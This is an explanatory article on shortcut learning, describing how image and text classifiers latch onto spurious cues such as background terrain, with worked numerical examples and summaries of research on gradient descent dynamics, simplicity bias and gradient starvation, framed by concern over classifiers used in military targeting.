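# Learned shortcuts in training data: how classifiers latch onto spurious cues and why this matters when they guide lethal decisions

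## How a classifier learns from examples and how a misleading cue enters the data

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to one of several categories, such as a photograph to "truck" or "car", an e-mail to "spam" or "not spam", or a job application to "invite" or "reject". Most classifiers today learn their rule from examples, without a programmer defining each category. If something incidental often appears with a category in the examples, such as the ground under a vehicle or a word on a résumé, the model can come to rely on it instead of what its developers meant it to recognise, and may still score very well. Researchers call this shortcut learning and have documented it in hiring tools, medical imaging and photo recognition. Military software that identifies vehicles in radar or video also learns from examples, and its errors can contribute to a decision to attack.

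A classifier that relies on a misleading cue is usually compared to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early 1900s, tapping out the answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small involuntary movements by the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

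### Training and testing

A computer represents a photograph as a long list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. A classifier is a formula that turns this list into a score for each category, and the category with the highest score is its answer. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, from a few thousand to many billions, and training sets their values.

Developers first assemble a training set, a collection of inputs that each carry the correct category as a label. They also choose a loss function, which measures how wrong an answer is. A common choice takes the probability that the classifier gave to the correct category and returns its negative logarithm. A classifier that gives "truck" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a truck incurs a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 incurs a loss of 2.30. An optimisation algorithm then works out in which direction each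 parameter would have to move to lower the average loss, moves all of them slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. In symbols, training searches for the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

where x_i is the i-th of n training inputs, y_i is its label, f_θ is the classifier and ℓ is the loss. Course notes from Duke University give the procedure its textbook name, empirical risk minimisation.

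Nothing in this expression describes a truck. Bell and Wang (2026) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm finds. Developers convey what they want mainly through the examples they supply.

A low loss on the training set is weak evidence of success, since a model with enough parameters can store every training image and its label. According to the slides of LMU's *Introduction to Machine Learning*, training error is probably too optimistic, and a reliable estimate needs independent, unseen data. Developers therefore split their data at random, train on one part and compute the score on the other. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" on which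 machine learning depends.

The random split produces a same-distribution test, in which the held-out examples come from the same process as the training examples. Researchers call this an "i.i.d. test", for "independent and identically distributed". A shifted test, or out-of-distribution test, uses data that differ systematically from the training data, such as pictures from another region or camera.

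### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show the difference between these tests with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network with three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the star was always at the top right or bottom left, and the moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to random guessing on pictures where location no longer predicted category. It had learned to use the object's location instead of its shape.

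At least three rules fit the training pictures: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three pass the same-distribution test, so that test can't distinguish them. A shifted test can, if it varies the right property. Randomising the size of the objects, for example, would make the pixel-counting rule fail but would not affect the location rule. The model's design also affects which rules it can learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have learned the location shortcut.

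They sort decision rules into four nested classes: all possible rules, the rules that classify the training data correctly, the rules that also work on test data from the same distribution, and the rules that also work on test data from a different distribution, which are the intended solutions. Applying one rule from each class to the stars and moons shows how the classes differ.

| Rule | Training data | Same-distribution test | Shifted test | Kind of rule |
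|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any white pixel means "star" | fails | fails | fails | no solution |
| Look up the stored training picture | passes | fails | fails | overfitting |
| Go by location | passes | passes | fails | shortcut |
| Go by shape | passes | passes | passes | intended solution |

Overfitting and shortcuts are easy to confuse because both produce a model that performs poorly in use. Developers routinely test models on held-out data, where an overfitted model does badly, so they can catch overfitting before anyone relies on the model. But a model that uses a shortcut does well on this test, possibly because of the shortcut.

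### When a correlation is spurious

Write y for the category and a for a cue, meaning any property of the input that a classifier can use to choose its answer. The cue and the category are correlated in the training data if

P(y | a) ≠ P(y),

that is, if learning the value of the cue changes the probability of the category. Good cues meet this condition too. A cargo bed makes it more probable that a vehicle is a truck, and nobody objects to a classifier that uses cargo beds. Something has to be added before the correlation counts as spurious, and researchers do not agree on what.

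In statistics, "spurious" has a causal meaning. Bell and Wang give the conventional definition, in which a correlation is spurious if it arises by chance or because a third variable drives both quantities. One popular test is to change one variable and see whether the other changes. A truck moved from sand to asphalt is still a truck, so the ground does not make it one. But a correlation can fail this test and still be dependable. In Bell and Wang's example, the tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, yet a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers on spurious correlations and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to correlations because they were irrelevant to the task, they did not hold in new data, a human would not have used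 them, or they did social harm.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, define a spurious cue as one that goes with the label in the training data but not in the test data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) instead defines a correlation as spurious if it links the answer to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. By this definition, the background of a bird photograph is a spurious cue for sorting birds by their bodies but a legitimate one for sorting them by habitat. The paper also disputes the definition in Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, which requires that the spurious attribute be non-predictive of the category. A cue that matches the category in every example in a dataset can be just as accidental as one that matches it in most.

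A spurious cue is a property that accompanies a category in the training data but does not define it and need not accompany it elsewhere. An intended cue, such as the shape of a vehicle, belongs to the thing itself. A shortcut is a learned decision rule that relies on a spurious cue, so it works on data like the training data and fails when the cue no longer accompanies the category. A dataset can contain a spurious cue without every model trained on it learning the shortcut. How much damage a shortcut does also depends on where people use the classifier, since the cue may be reliable in one place but not in another.

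### Trucks on sand, cars on asphalt

Suppose a team has 1,000 aerial pictures, 500 of trucks and 500 of cars. Of the trucks, 475 stand on sand and 25 on asphalt. Of the cars, 475 stand on asphalt and 25 on sand. A picture picked at random has a 0.5 probability of showing a truck, but if the ground is sand, the probability is 475/500, or 0.95. A classifier that has learned only the rule "sand means truck, asphalt means car" would therefore label 950 of the 1,000 pictures correctly.

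| Group | Pictures | Answer of the rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks on sand | 475 | truck | 100% |
| Cars on asphalt | 475 | car | 100% |
| Trucks on asphalt | 25 | car | 0% |
| Cars on sand | 25 | truck | 0% |

Each row is a group, meaning all the examples that share one category and one value of the cue. The 50 pictures in the last two rows are counterexamples, in which the spurious cue points to the wrong category. The rule is right on the other 950 of the 1,000 pictures, so it scores 95% in training. If the team sets aside a random fifth of the pictures as a test set, it will hold about 190 ordinary cases and 10 counterexamples, so the expected score is again 95%.

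In another place, the surface may be unrelated to the type of vehicle. If half of the trucks and half of the cars stand on sand there, the rule scores 50%, no better than a coin toss. If the pairing is reversed, with 95% of trucks on asphalt and 95% of cars on sand, it scores 5%. In every case, including the earlier score of 95%, the accuracy equals the share of vehicles standing on the surface that was usual for their type in training.

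A second classifier might go by the outline of the vehicle and be right 90% of the time in each of the four groups. It would score 90% in all three places, but a team that chose by the held-out score would pick the sand rule, which is ahead by five points. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a classifier does worst, reverses the ranking, with 90% for the outline rule and 0% for the sand rule. Ye and colleagues make the same contrast in terms of loss, comparing the average over all examples with the largest average loss in any one group. Training ordinarily minimises the average over all examples. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) explains that this gives large groups more influence, so a model can perform well on average and badly on small groups.

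Worst-group accuracy has two drawbacks. It can be calculated only if someone thought to record the surface for every picture. The groups that matter most are also the smallest, so their accuracy is hard to measure reliably. The random fifth would contain about five trucks on asphalt, so a single picture would change that group's accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

The numbers are invented, but benchmarks with this structure exist. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a training set in which 88% of the cat pictures are indoors and 88% of the dog pictures are outdoors, so the rule "indoors means cat" would be right 88% of the time. The correlation can also be complete. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) mentions the extreme case in which some groups are missing from the training data. If all 500 trucks had stood on sand and all 500 cars on asphalt, the sand rule would get every picture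 right in both the training set and the held-out set.

### How the cue gets into the data

Some of these correlations exist in the world before anyone collects data. Cows stand on grass far more often than on beaches, so even a perfectly representative sample of cow photographs would show that pattern. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such correlations world-induced and separates them from sampling-induced ones, which appear because the dataset is a distorted sample of the world. Careful sampling helps reduce only the sampling-induced kind, so a team that wants photographs of cows on beaches has to look for them specifically.

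Misleading cues often enter the data when a team collects each category separately. A team might photograph trucks at a desert range in July and cars in a parking lot in November, with a different camera. The truck pictures then share a season, a quality of light and a sensor, and the car pictures share different ones. Some of these differences are invisible to a person who checks the images. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 visual encoders, networks that convert an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The researchers masked 95% of each picture, which removed nearly all information about its content, and trained a simple classifier to identify the camera's manufacturer from the encoders' output. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would have been right 11% of the time. With some encoders, the classifier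 was right more than 30% of the time, which is far from reliable but was achieved using only the margin of the picture. Traces of image processing were much stronger. Using whole pictures and the best encoders, the researchers could recover the level of file compression, sharpening or resizing more than 80% of the time. The traces improved or damaged object recognition, depending on how they lined up with the categories.

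An older check works on the same principle. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes how Model and Shamir, in 2015, cut a small, seemingly blank piece of background out of each image in several object-recognition benchmarks and used the pieces to compare how biased the benchmarks were. Since the pieces contain no part of the object, a classifier that can name the object from them is using some other cue in the image.

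Merging datasets can create a cue that neither had alone. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined chest X-ray datasets from hospitals where the share of pneumonia cases ranged from 1.3% to 6.8%. Because these rates differed, the hospital an image came from helped predict pneumonia in the merged data. In 43% of the combinations they tried, adding a second hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy across both hospitals.

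In confounding, a third factor influences both the category and the cue. For example, an army might give its supply units more trucks and also station those units in the desert. The type of unit then affects both the vehicle and the ground, so ordinary pictures will tend to show trucks on sand. Collecting equal numbers of trucks and cars would not help, because the trucks would still appear on sand more often than the cars.

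The people who write and label the examples can also introduce misleading cues. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) deals with text datasets in which negation words such as "not" tend to accompany the label "refutes". Adding "not" is an easy way to turn a true statement into a false one. A model trained in the ordinary way was almost perfect on refuted claims that contained a negation, but only half as accurate on supported claims that contained one. In image data, an annotator who cannot identify a blurred vehicle may label it according to the road it is on, so the label depends partly on the road surface. If the test set is labelled the same way, the resulting errors will count as correct answers.

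Near-duplicates cause a different problem. Suppose a drone films one truck for a minute at 30 frames per second. That gives 1,800 almost identical pictures, and a random split will put some in both the training set and the test set. A model that has memorised this one truck, including its tarpaulin and the shadow beside it, will then pass the test. The held-out score would normally reveal this overfitting, but here the test set is not independent of the training data, so the memorised details behave like a shortcut. Google's *Datasets*, a lesson for developers, says the test set should contain no duplicates from the training set. For video, this means putting each recording entirely in one set or the other, and preferably doing the same with each location or day.

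### Why more data of the same kind leave the cue in place

Collecting more examples removes one type of false cue, the type that arises by chance. If a data set has ten pictures, five from each category, and each picture has an even chance of having some irrelevant property, the chance that this property matches the labels in at least nine pictures is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. An image has many properties, and among a thousand like this one, about eleven would look like good cues. With 1,000 pictures, such a property would almost never match at least 90% of the labels by chance.

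The link between trucks and sand comes from where the team takes its pictures, so taking more pictures in the same places does not remove it. If the team photographs 50,000 trucks and 50,000 cars there, about 47,500 of the trucks will stand on sand, because a larger sample brings the proportions closer to those of the process that produced it. The number of counterexamples grows from 50 to about 5,000, which helps someone who knows about the surface and wants to measure each group separately. But they are still one twentieth of the examples in the average loss, and the sand rule still scores 95% in training and on held-out pictures. Geirhos and colleagues likewise conclude that scaling up a real dataset by some orders of magnitude does not remove the opportunities for shortcuts.

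In 2011, Torralba and Efros introduced "Name That Dataset", a game in which a model has to name the dataset an image came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, tried it with three large web collections, where guessing would be right a third of the time. Their network was right on 84.7% of held-out images, and one with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Held-out accuracy rose with more training images. Liu and He concluded that the networks find patterns that generalise, some of them related to what the images show.

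Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, suspected that networks were instead detecting traces of image resizing. The three collections differ in typical image size. Developers resize all images to a common format before training, which leaves faint marks that depend on the original size. To isolate these marks, they shrank each image, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these differences identified the correct collection 88% to 89% of the time, slightly better than networks trained on the ordinary images. The differences still contain fine edges, so some picture content may have survived. A second experiment largely addressed this problem. They generated 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in only one of the collections, and the networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to that collection.

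On this account, more training images help because they let the model learn each collection's mix of image sizes more exactly. The evidence for this last step is weaker. Saleknia and Sabokrou show that larger samples match the distribution of sizes more closely, but they did not repeat the training at several sample sizes with resolution held constant. Content probably also plays some part, because when they grouped the images by what they depicted, without using the dataset labels, the groups matched the collections 47% of the time, which is above chance. Whatever the mix of size and content, the patterns were specific to the collections, and a network trained on more images from those collections used the patterns better and scored higher on held-out images.

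## Why training prefers an easy cue to the intended one

When a dataset contains both an intended cue and a spurious one, several rules can fit it, and the training algorithm determines which one the classifier learns. Neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to all parameters to lower the average loss. A spurious cue can influence the first adjustment more than the intended cue does, even if the spurious cue is less reliable and the model has only two parameters.

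### A classifier with two cues

Let the label y be +1 for a truck and −1 for a car, and let each picture consist of two numbers. The object cue x₁ describes the vehicle's shape and always equals y. The background cue x₂ equals 3y in 95% of the examples and −3y in the other 5%, the counterexamples. The factor of 3 makes the background a stronger signal than the object, as it might be if the ground fills most of the picture. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies a general form of this dataset that allows any size of background cue and any share of counterexamples.

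The classifier computes a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and answers "truck" if it is positive and "car" if it is negative. Multiplying the score by y gives the margin m, which is positive whenever the answer is right. The logistic loss of an example is

ℓ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m)).

It is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 3.05 at a margin of −3. Gradient descent adds to each weight a small multiple of the average, over all examples, of

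y·x / (1 + e^m),

where x is the cue that belongs to that weight. The denominator means that an example with a large positive margin has almost no effect on the weights.

Training starts with both weights at zero, so every margin is 0 and every example counts equally. The average of y·x₁ is 1 and the average of y·x₂ is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7, so the first step moves the weights in the ratio 1 to 2.7. The margin is now proportional to 1 + 3 × 2.7 = 9.1 for an ordinary example and 1 − 3 × 2.7 = −7.1 for a counterexample, so the classifier gets all the counterexamples wrong.

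The first training step depends on a cue's size as well as its reliability, so it can favor the background cue even though only the object cue is perfectly reliable. If the two cues were the same size, the ratio would be 1 to 0.9 in the object cue's favor, and the classifier would get the counterexamples right from the start. When the background cue is three times as large, the first step misclassifies them even if the background matches the label in only 56% of the examples.

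With a step size of 0.1, training continues roughly as follows.

| Steps | Object weight | Background weight | Margin, ordinary examples | Margin, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.46 | −0.36 |
| 35 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 2.8 | −1.8 |
| 230 | 1.9 | 0.62 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| 3,500 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 6.4 | 3.5 |

For about the first 35 steps, the classifier gets worse on the counterexamples. By then it gives their correct category a probability of only 14%, and they account for almost two thirds of the remaining loss although they are one twentieth of the data. They then dominate the updates, and the object weight catches up. The classifier first gets them right after about 230 steps. If the developers stop training before that, it gives the same answers as the sand rule.

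Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if some weighted sum of the cues classifies every training example correctly, unlimited training by gradient descent on the logistic loss turns the weights towards the maximum-margin solution. This solution has the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that give every training example a margin of at least 1. In the two-cue model, ordinary examples require w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 and counterexamples require w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1. Adding the two conditions gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is (1, 0), which relies only on the object cue.

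If the training data contain no counterexamples, only the first condition remains, and the smallest weights that satisfy it are (0.1, 0.3). Using the object cue alone would require a weight of 1, making the sum of squared weights ten times as large. With the smaller weights, a counterexample that turns up later has a margin of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the classifier gets it wrong. More training on the same data would not help, because every step moves the weights in the ratio 1 to 3.

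The two-cue model simplifies a lot. It receives the vehicle's shape as a number, whereas a neural network has to construct it from pixels. Its counterexamples are all identical, so it cannot memorise them individually. Its object cue is never ambiguous. It also assumes that the background cue is larger, without defining what "larger" means in a photograph. Most research on why networks learn shortcuts removes one of these simplifications.

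Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, extended the first-step argument to neural networks. They used a standard approximation for very wide networks, in which the output changes almost linearly with the parameters. Early in training, they proved, the network gets counterexamples wrong on average if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c,

where α is the share of examples in which the spurious cue matches the label, and β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and the intended cue. They deliberately leave "strength" undefined. If it means the square of a cue's size, the condition for the two-cue model is 9 × 0.9 > 1, which agrees with the calculation above. They also trained ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Every few epochs they showed it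 the full training pictures, the birds alone and the backgrounds alone. Its response to the backgrounds rose much faster than its response to the birds.

### Simplicity bias

A background colour is easier to compute than the shape of a vehicle. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) makes this idea precise by measuring a cue's complexity as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that cue alone. One piece is enough if all trucks lie above some value and all cars below it, but the boundary needs four if trucks and cars alternate in five bands.

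In their image experiment, Shah and colleagues stacked two small pictures on top of each other. In one category, a handwritten 0 stood above a photograph of a car, and in the other, a handwritten 1 stood above a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to tell the categories apart, and a network trained only on the vehicles reached 95.4% accuracy. Four standard networks trained on 50,000 stacked pictures reached 100%. The researchers then replaced one half of each test picture with the same half of a randomly chosen picture. Accuracy fell to chance when they replaced the digits, but replacing the vehicles changed neither the networks' answers nor the distribution of their scores, so the networks had learned nothing usable about cars and trucks.

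This experiment only shows what happens when the simple cue predicts every label. A second experiment used artificial data in which the simple cue could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each of several complex cues could predict all of them. Without the simple cue, small networks reached 100% accuracy on test data. With it, they relied on it exclusively and reached about 95%, even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. Their training accuracy was between 98% and nearly 100%, so they must have fitted most of the training examples that the simple cue missed in ways that did not carry over to new ones. In this case, the preference for the simple cue lowered accuracy even on test data from the same distribution as the training data.

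*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a similar result for ordinary training of a two-layer network with logistic loss. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry alone predicts it. The third entry equals the label in most examples. The network's response to the third entry grows exponentially at first and then more slowly, while its response to the first two stays small. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third entry equals the label and 0% on the rest, after about as much training as the network would need to learn the intended rule if the third entry were uninformative.

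The proof holds only if the share of counterexamples shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence that the network learns the intended rule later. The network still keeps the shortcut, splitting into two separate parts, one for each rule.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) examines how many counterexamples it takes to make the complex rule worthwhile. It treats learning as data compression, where the aim is to minimize the length of the rule plus the length of the corrections needed to recover the labels. As an invented example, suppose a shape rule takes 10,000 bits more to write down than the sand rule, but the sand rule is wrong for 5% of the pictures, and correcting it takes about 0.29 bits per picture on average. The shape rule then gives the shorter total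 length once there are more than about 35,000 pictures. If there are no counterexamples, the sand rule needs no corrections and its total stays shorter however many pictures there are. Marty and colleagues found that neural networks on a partly synthetic benchmark moved from simple to complex cues in the order that the theory predicts. More data of the same kind can therefore help a network abandon a shortcut if it includes enough counterexamples.

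### Gradient starvation

The update formula in the two-cue model suggests why a network might never learn the second cue. Each example affects the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the example's margin. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training and falls to 0.06 at a margin of 2.8. Once the background has produced a large margin for the ordinary examples, they contribute little to learning anything else, even though they contain plenty of information about shape.

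*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described it for cues that differ in frequency, with common ones slowing down the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed a more general theory. They write s₁ and s₂ for the strengths of two cues and z₂* for the network's response to the second cue at the end of training. If the first cue is stronger and the two overlap in the examples, then

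dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0,

which means that strengthening the first cue weakens what the network learns about the second. The proof uses the same wide-network approximation as Fazla and Hashemi's.

Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two interlocking groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Longer training, other optimisers and the usual forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary.

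Another experiment used coloured handwritten digits. The task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9, and the colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test, while an identical network trained on grey digits scored 73.0%. This is weaker evidence for starvation than it seems, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. Shape could predict at most 75% of them, so colour was the better cue in training, and any method that maximises training accuracy would have used it.

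Their experiment with photographs of celebrities avoids part of this problem because hair colour is visible in the pictures. The network had to separate blond from dark hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,000 training pictures showed blond men. It classified 94.6% of test pictures correctly overall, but only 40.4% in the worst group. A penalty on large scores, which keeps well-classified examples from dropping out of the updates, raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2%. This improvement would be expected if starvation was the cause, but the researchers tuned the penalty separately for each category, and it might also affect other mechanisms.

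Starvation can also be useful. If the strongest cues are reliable, a network that stops learning once it has learned them is less likely to pick up noise. Pezeshki and colleagues retell a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book will learn to follow the arrows. They argue that this is less of a problem than the network's failure to learn chess, because the book contains everything needed to learn it.

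### Two kinds of skew

Explanations based on simplicity assume that the intended cue is harder to compute. Nagarajan and colleagues asked whether a shortcut can arise when it is not. In the tasks they analysed, the intended cues predict every label, a linear classifier can use them, and the spurious cue is sometimes wrong. They found two ways training can still lead a classifier to rely on the spurious cue.

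The first, called statistical skew, is the slow recovery in the two-cue model. With counterexamples present, the maximum-margin solution ignores the background, but the ratio of the background weight to the object weight shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. In the table, the background weight settles at about 0.49 while the object weight keeps growing very slowly. The ratio falls to one tenth after about 3,500 steps and to one twentieth after about 420,000.

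To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a balanced dataset in which every picture appeared once with a matching spurious cue and once with a contradictory one. They then copied the matching pictures until these outnumbered the others by ten to one. The copies added no new information and left the maximum-margin solution unchanged, but networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the spurious cue, both for handwritten digits and for photographs of objects. A thousand nearly identical video frames of one truck on sand could have a similar effect.

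The second mechanism, geometric skew, persists even with unlimited training. In real image data, unlike the two-cue model, examples of a category differ from one another, and some are harder to classify than others. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the more examples a classifier has to separate by their intended cues, the larger its weights must be. Separating 50 pictures this way takes smaller weights than separating 1,000. A maximum-margin classifier can therefore economise by using the background for the 950 ordinary pictures and the object for the 50 counterexamples. If r is the size of the weights needed for the counterexamples alone, divided by the size needed for all examples, and the background cue has size 1, then its weight w_s satisfies

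1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1.

The background weight is at least 0.6 when counterexamples are so rare that r is 0.04, but it must be close to 0 when they are as common as ordinary examples and r is close to 1.

The same geometry can produce a shortcut that a person looking at the images would not notice. In one experiment, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, and the tint was unrelated to the animal. Accuracy still fell by at least 20 percentage points when all the test photographs were green. Nagarajan and colleagues traced the drop to a correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels.

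### Memorising the counterexamples

A network with enough parameters can keep the shortcut and still get every training example right by memorising the exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested how this depends on model size. They gave all groups equal total weight in the loss, which should discourage shortcuts. On the celebrity photographs, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on test data. Larger networks had lower average error, but their worst-group error rose above 60%, even though they made no errors on the training pictures. On Waterbirds, a small model reached a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models large enough to fit all the training data did no better than 42.4%. Without the equal weighting, worst-group error was high at every size.

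Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how much the network must memorise under each rule. In the 1,000 vehicle pictures, the sand rule is right 95% of the time and the outline rule 90%. To fit the training set perfectly, a network that uses the sand rule has to memorise 50 pictures, and one that uses the outline rule has to memorise 100. Memorising more pictures takes larger weights, and gradient descent tends towards small ones, so the network learns the sand rule. Counting the counterexamples more heavily in the loss does not change this, because the network already fits them.

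Both predictions of this explanation held in simulations. Increasing model size reduced accuracy on the worst group more when counterexamples were rarer and when the spurious cue was less noisy than the intended one. When the groups were equally large, larger models did better on all of them. Sagawa and colleagues also proved, for a simplified linear model, that a sufficiently large classifier gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong under conditions where a small one gets less than a quarter wrong. The proof applies only to datasets in which at most about one example in 2,000 is a counterexample, far fewer than in their image experiments.

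The intended cue in this account is noisy, but training can prefer a shortcut even when the intended cue is perfect. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, using a linear task with a perfect intended cue and a larger spurious one. The trained model classified the ordinary examples by the shortcut, overfitted the counterexamples, and did worse than chance on test data where the shortcut relationship had changed. Its training loss was around one billionth, so it did not fail because training stopped too early. The two-cue model recovers with long training because it has only those two cues to fit a counterexample. A real image has thousands of incidental details that a network can use instead.

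### Availability and predictivity

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two properties that the two-cue model combines in the number 2.7. Predictivity is how often a cue indicates the correct label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the cue from the input, for instance because it is large, appears in many places or needs little processing. They generated artificial data in which they could set each property independently, then measured a network's shortcut bias, which is the difference between its use of the cues and that of a statistically optimal classifier.

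The intended cue predicted 90% of the labels. Networks preferred the spurious cue when it was equally predictive but more available. When it was available enough, they preferred it even if it was less predictive. When the spurious cue predicted 85% of the labels and had 64 times the amplitude of the intended cue, the bias toward it increased with the number of layers.

Hermann and colleagues created images of a circle and a square, each with a colour that partly predicted the label, and varied the shapes' sizes. A standard image network relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable guide. This may help explain why backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the object, often become shortcuts. The researchers then tested this on Waterbirds. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds whose background suggested the wrong label fell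 much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background or removing its colour each improved accuracy on these birds. By the same reasoning, a classifier would be especially prone to relying on the background when the object is a small vehicle in a wide aerial picture.

### Where the explanations conflict

The accounts differ on whether shortcuts need a nonlinear network. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models had little bias towards available cues, and proved under several approximations that a linear network has no such bias and that a network with one nonlinear layer has one. Yet the two-cue classifier is linear and starts out with a strong bias. Timing explains part of the difference, since Hermann and colleagues examined trained models and the two-cue classifier stops relying on its shortcut if training continues. The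 data also differ. Both of Hermann and colleagues' cues were noisy, whereas the linear models of Sagawa, Puli and their colleagues had extra inputs that let them memorise exceptions.

Researchers disagree more sharply about margins. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, presents the drift towards the maximum-margin solution as a reason why trained models work well on new data. Puli and colleagues blame the same drift for shortcuts. Shah and colleagues argue that a classifier with a large margin would use all the available cues, and that networks learn shortcuts because they fail to find such a classifier. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that these views can be reconciled, because a network can have a large margin in its internal representation, where the theory measures it, but a small one in the space of actual pictures. In that case, a large margin protects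 against a changed background only if the representation contains the object.

Researchers also disagree about how randomness in training affects shortcut learning. Networks usually compute each training step from a small random batch of examples, which makes the steps noisy. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, conclude from a mathematical model that steps computed from the whole dataset favour the shortcut, while noisy steps favour the intended cue. In their experiments with coloured digits, networks learned colour before digits, and smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias. LaBonte and Muthukumar, however, proved that training with random batches leads to the shortcut. Their proof requires very large batches, which remove most of the noise, so the two results may be compatible. Li and colleagues also assume that the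 network already contains separate parts for the two cues, and they study its long-run behaviour. In their experiments, noise in the pictures themselves made the shortcut bias worse.

Researchers do not agree on what "simple" means. Shah and colleagues count the pieces of a decision boundary, Marty and colleagues count bits, and Hermann and colleagues vary a cue's size and how easily it can be extracted. A uniform stretch of sand is simple in all three senses, so an experiment with ordinary photographs cannot show which one matters. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that classical learning theory has a proof that choosing from a simple class of models leads to good results on new data, but that no comparable proof exists for the newer accounts, which call an individual trained network simple. A network's tendency to learn simple rules therefore does not guarantee that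 the rule it has learned will hold up, even on data like the training data.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

The explanations above apply when a property of the data or the algorithm favours one cue, but sometimes neither determines which cue a model learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that follow different rules but do equally well on test data from the training distribution. A model that follows the intended rule would score as well as the others, but nothing in the procedure selects it. The paper distinguishes this from a structural conflict, in which the most accurate model for the training distribution has to use the spurious cue. The coloured digits with wrong labels are such a conflict, and *Spurious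 Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a class of regression models that relying on a spurious cue can lower the error on data like the training data.

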